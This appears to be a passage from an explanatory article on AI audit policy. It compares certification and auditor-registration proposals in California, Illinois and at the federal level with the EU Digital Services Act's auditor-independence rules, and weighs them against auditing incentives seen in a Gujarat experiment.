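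Under the 2025 text of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate could use it as a defence if sued over an injury. This would give developers a reason to seek scrutiny, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers that depend on fees would have a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's plants and auditors had the same incentives before the experiment. The scheme's success would depend on the attorney general checking the certifiers' work and withdrawing approval from bad ones.

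In its 2025 text, AB 1405 would instead require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would allow the public to report their misconduct. The register would make it easier to trace an auditor who had passed several products that later failed, but it would not itself cause any audits to take place. SB 53, which is already law, requires the largest developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, though a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

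Illinois SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act also contain audit provisions. Given the Gujarat findings, the questions to ask about any such provision are who selects the auditor, where the fee comes from, and whether anyone repeats a sample of the work.

The Digital Services Act sets stricter rules on auditor independence than any AI company has accepted. In the 12 months before an audit, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years running, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. If lawmakers copied the rule on related services for AI, someone would have to decide whether helping banks install Claude is "related" to auditing Claude's safety.

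Governments can also employ evaluators, so that they don't depend on the companies they assess for fees or future business. Politics can still limit their access to models. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration was blocking American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests, according to Reuters.
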